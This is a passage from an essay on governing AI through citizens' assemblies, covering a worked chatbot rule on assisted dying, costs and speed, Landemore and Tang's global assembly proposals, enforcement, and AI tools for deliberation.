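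The case for applying this record to AI is weakest when a company commissions the assembly. The company would write the question, supply much of the evidence and decide what to do with an answer that might cost it money. Governments have interests too, but opposition parties and journalists usually watch them more closely than they watch a company. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for rating how far AI organizations use democratic processes to make decisions, and how good those processes are. Such a rating could reveal when a company consults the public only on minor decisions.

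Irish voters could have rejected what their assembly proposed. If an assembly set a chatbot's rule without a referendum, Lafont's objection to blind deference would be harder to answer, because users would have no chance to reject the rule. They could switch to another chatbot, but few people will know what rule a chatbot follows on assisted dying until they need to ask about the subject.

### One question worked through

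Suppose a developer asks a panel how its chatbot should respond when an adult in a country with a law like France's writes that she has incurable cancer and is thinking of requesting an assisted death. Parliament has already decided whether assisted dying should be legal, so the members have to decide what the chatbot should do for someone considering it. The organizers could divide that question into separate votes, as in Ireland.

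| Vote | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| May the chatbot discuss her choice? | yes, or only refer her to a doctor |
| What may it do? | explain the law, set out the arguments, help her prepare to see her doctor, give an opinion |
| When must it hold back? | signs of a sudden crisis, pressure from others, a user who may be under 18 |
| What must it always mention? | palliative care, or nothing in particular |

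The panel would not vote on instructions for ending a life, because the law leaves the procedure to medical staff. Members who oppose assisted dying could still vote on the exceptions and on palliative care. Suppose a majority decides that the chatbot may explain the law and the arguments on both sides but may not give an opinion, must mention palliative care, and must offer crisis support if the person seems to be in immediate danger. The panel would then have settled a general rule and its main exception. It could also explain in its report why a minority wanted the chatbot only to refer the person to a doctor, much as the French end-of-life convention did for its own minority.

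The panel could also decide how cautious the chatbot should be. Suppose 1,000 people ask about assisted dying, and 50 of them are in a sudden crisis. On one setting, the chatbot recognizes 45 of the 50 but wrongly treats 95 of the other 950 as being in crisis. On a more cautious setting, it recognizes 48 but wrongly treats 285 of the others as being in crisis. It therefore recognizes three more people in crisis but denies 190 more the conversation they asked for. Testers have to establish these numbers, but the panel could choose between the settings because that choice is a value judgment.

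No panel could judge each conversation as it arises. A woman might tell the chatbot that she meets the legal conditions, that her pain is bearable, and that she does not want to be a burden on her daughter. Members may have made an exception for pressure from others without considering whether a wish not to be a burden counts as pressure. If just ten such yes-or-no features mattered, there would be 1,024 combinations. Discussing each for ten minutes would take members about 28 six-hour days, slightly longer than the whole end-of-life convention. The chatbot would therefore have to interpret the rule, and the company's staff would have to judge whether it had interpreted the rule well.

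Members could meet again after a year and read, say, 200 test conversations. They would probably notice common faults, but a fault that occurs in one conversation in a hundred would have about a 13 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

The OECD's averages for cases up to 2019, plus twelve weeks of preparation, give a rough idea of the cost.

| | Citizens' jury | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
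| Days of meetings | 4 | 19 |
| Preparation and meetings | 17 weeks | 59 weeks |
| One question in one country | €67,000 | €1.8 million |
| One question in ten countries | €670,000 | €18 million |
| Fifty questions in ten countries | €33.5 million | €900 million |

A large developer could easily afford to put this one question to juries in several countries. Putting fifty questions to full assemblies in ten countries would require about 45,000 members as well as the money. Juries are cheaper, but chance can skew a jury of 34 more than an assembly of 90.

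Developers often release several new models in 59 weeks. Better answers from a new model would not by themselves make the panel's rule obsolete, but the rule might become obsolete if the model could contact a doctor on the woman's behalf, which members had not considered.

### Competence and speed

Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would choose the response within limits an assembly had helped set in advance.

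This proposed division is the best reply to doubts about competence, because members mainly make judgments that expertise alone cannot supply. Xiyue cites the French climate convention as an example of applying values to a collective goal. The convention's record fits the division fairly well, since members made choices about fairness and burdens, while nobody could tell them whether their package would meet the emissions target. The division is less clear in an emergency, because someone has to decide what counts as one, and members cannot set precise limits for a kind of incident that nobody has foreseen.

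Training could also help. Frazier's proposal for an American council on AI constitutions would give members a three-month briefing before their two-year terms, far more preparation than the Irish or French members had. But experts from government and industry would compile the briefing materials, so companies could influence members before they had discussed anything.

The most striking claims about speed come from Taiwan. Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, says that in 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes. It then chose 447 people to discuss the problem. In an interview published by archive.tw (2025), Tang says that the organizers used stratified selection among volunteers and that online deliberations can run in about 45 rooms of ten people at once. In another archive.tw transcript,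 Tang adds that members had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further.

Most members wanted advertisers to verify their identity and platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned advertisements. Tang says parliament passed one law in May, after a deliberation in March, and another in July. If a mini-public can contribute to legislation this quickly, the 59 weeks in the table are not a minimum.

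However, Tang was in the government that organized the process. Tang's account does not separate what members added from what the government already planned. In Berlin, making that distinction reduced 43 claimed successes to two. The subject was also easier than assisted dying, because hardly anyone defends fraud. When the interviewer asked whether Taiwan had trouble reaching people who do not usually participate, Tang answered "Not at all", which is hard to believe given the recruitment data from other countries.

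An earlier Taiwanese case shows that agreement can leave a dispute unresolved. In 2015, about 900 people voted online on statements about the ride-hailing company Uber, according to *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, an article on the Korean news site Pressian. Ninety-five percent agreed that the government should use the opportunity to improve the taxi industry. At a public meeting, Uber and the taxi drivers both made concessions. The following year, a new law increased the fines for Uber drivers. The drivers protested, and Uber left the country for a time. Few people would oppose better taxis, so agreement on that statement did not settle whether Uber should be allowed to operate.

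### Companies as hosts

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a global process that would proceed at three speeds, with AI companies doing much of the early work. The companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People from around the world would then discuss and revise the draft online. Finally, national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could amend or replace the text.

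She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy because its contributors might not be representative. She also expects the models to distort it, citing a comparison by *The Economist* in which the values in 25 models' output were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding them.

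The comparison is weaker than it looks, because women eventually gained votes for the parliaments that could change those constitutions, while users would have no vote in a company that decided to stop after the first draft. Her suggestion that the United Nations convene the final assembly is a better safeguard, intended to prevent companies from keeping control of a process they started.

### A global assembly to set the pace

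In September, Landemore took a stricter position on independence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay she wrote with Tang, calls for a global assembly on how fast the most capable AI systems should be developed, independent of both AI companies and national governments. The two proposals are compatible if companies may host a consultation on what AI is for but have no control over a decision on how fast they may proceed.

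The essay responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for AI models to be improved more slowly. The heads of rival companies agreed, but Landemore and Tang argue that their agreement is not enough, because each company and each government fears that the others will race ahead. They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone.

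Suppose two developers each get 4 points if both slow down. A developer that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. A developer should therefore slow down if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. If inspectors raise its confidence from 50 to 90 percent, its expected score from slowing down rises from 2 to 3.6, which is more than the 3 it would get from racing. Landemore and Tang conclude that the parties need verification and a witness they all find credible. Evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

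The argument depends on the scores. If racing against a developer that slows down were worth 5 points, racing would be the better choice whatever the other developer did, and a credible witness would not help. A government may see the contest this way if it doubts the danger or values military superiority highly. The Eunews opinion piece *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. These statements could be bargaining positions, but they do not suggest that either government is only waiting for assurance.

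There is little precedent for an assembly slowing anything down against a government's wishes. None of the 488 climate recommendations that Pfeffer's team audited made a government abandon a plan or reverse its position. A global assembly would also need permission to recruit in China, and its Chinese members would have to be able to disagree with their government safely. Without both, it might not be credible to anyone.

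Landemore and Tang's idea goes back at least to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which argued for using randomly selected citizens to govern AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject.

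### Who would have to obey

An independent assembly can still have no power over anyone. In her August essay, Landemore compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential arrangements for chips. But other countries would have to impose those penalties, and the leading AI powers would be the hardest to exclude.

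Campaigners for a citizens' track want to attach public deliberation to existing institutions. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In its white paper, Citizens' Track on AI proposes "docking points" where these bodies would consider the results of deliberations around the world. It also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would link them to global talks. In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data asks the UN to identify questions for local assemblies, which would report to the 2027 Dialogue.

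A single global assembly is only one option. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies described five options in 2024, including regional panels to comment on scientific reports, a network of local discussions, and a body that would pay existing assemblies to consider AI. These would cost less than starting a new institution for every question but would still depend on officials to act on the results.

The white paper claims that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". The audits of climate assemblies give this little support, since they found few cases where an assembly broke a deadlock, all within single countries. A docking point might also be no more than a duty to listen, and the Scottish government's duty to respond had no clear effect on policy. Global Network Initiative reports a similar complaint from participants at a 2026 meeting in Geneva, who thought existing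 AI forums had not moved "from symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities.

DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that no public authority at the global level has "teeth or enforcement mechanisms". It favors local and regional assemblies on AI, along with assemblies on EU policy, which would at least advise authorities with some power. A city government, for example, can choose which AI systems its offices buy.

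Frazier applies the same idea to the American federal government. His council of 100 would choose three constitutions from texts submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could reject all three, but would lose access to federal contracts that required one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could reconvene the council if AI capabilities changed enough to make a constitution inadequate.

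This is the most practical reply to the question of who would be bound, because it uses the government's existing buying power. But the government would have to adopt the scheme and keep to it when the council chose something unwelcome. A company could also sell the government a compliant model and everyone else a different one, so the terminally ill woman would benefit only if her chatbot also followed the council's choice.

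### AI tools inside assemblies

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) accepts that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale. It distinguishes AI tools that strengthen members' abilities from tools that replace them. Live translation lets members answer one another directly. A program that writes a member's contribution, or presents its own summary of the discussion as what the group said, does part of the members' deliberation for them.

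Tang describes software from Stanford that prompts quiet people to speak and limits interruptions without a human facilitator. Language models then combine the transcripts from all the rooms and look for proposals that few people strongly dislike. One method Tang mentions, the proportional veto core, lets a group block a share of the possible outcomes roughly proportional to its share of the members. A 30 percent minority could block nearly 30 percent of the outcomes, but under majority rule it might block none.

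These tools could make large and multilingual meetings much cheaper, but they would not increase the share of people who accept an invitation, and members would still need time to think. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, cites Engaged California, an AI-assisted state platform where people are discussing AI's effects on work. Tino Cuéllar, a former judge who helped design the platform, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move illustrates how closely the people who design public consultations on AI can be connected to AI companies, though it is not evidence that the platform is biased.

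AI facilitators can also influence members in ways that human ones do not. 聯合新聞網's *韓國瑜：嘗試在民主治理中導入AI 開啟更多可能性* reports on a Taiwanese forum where AI agents led citizens in discussing phones in schools. One agent's voice was based on Tang's, and members may give more weight to a suggestion made in a well-known public figure's voice.

Summaries are probably a greater risk, because they affect which ideas members consider next. Suppose 12 of 45 tables want the chatbot only to refer the dying woman to a doctor. A model trained to emphasize individual choice might describe them as a few dissenters, or report their view as general support for palliative care. A company that made both the summarizing model and the chatbot under discussion would have an interest in the result. Organizers could have a few people and models from several companies summarize the same transcripts separately, then let members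 correct the summaries before voting.
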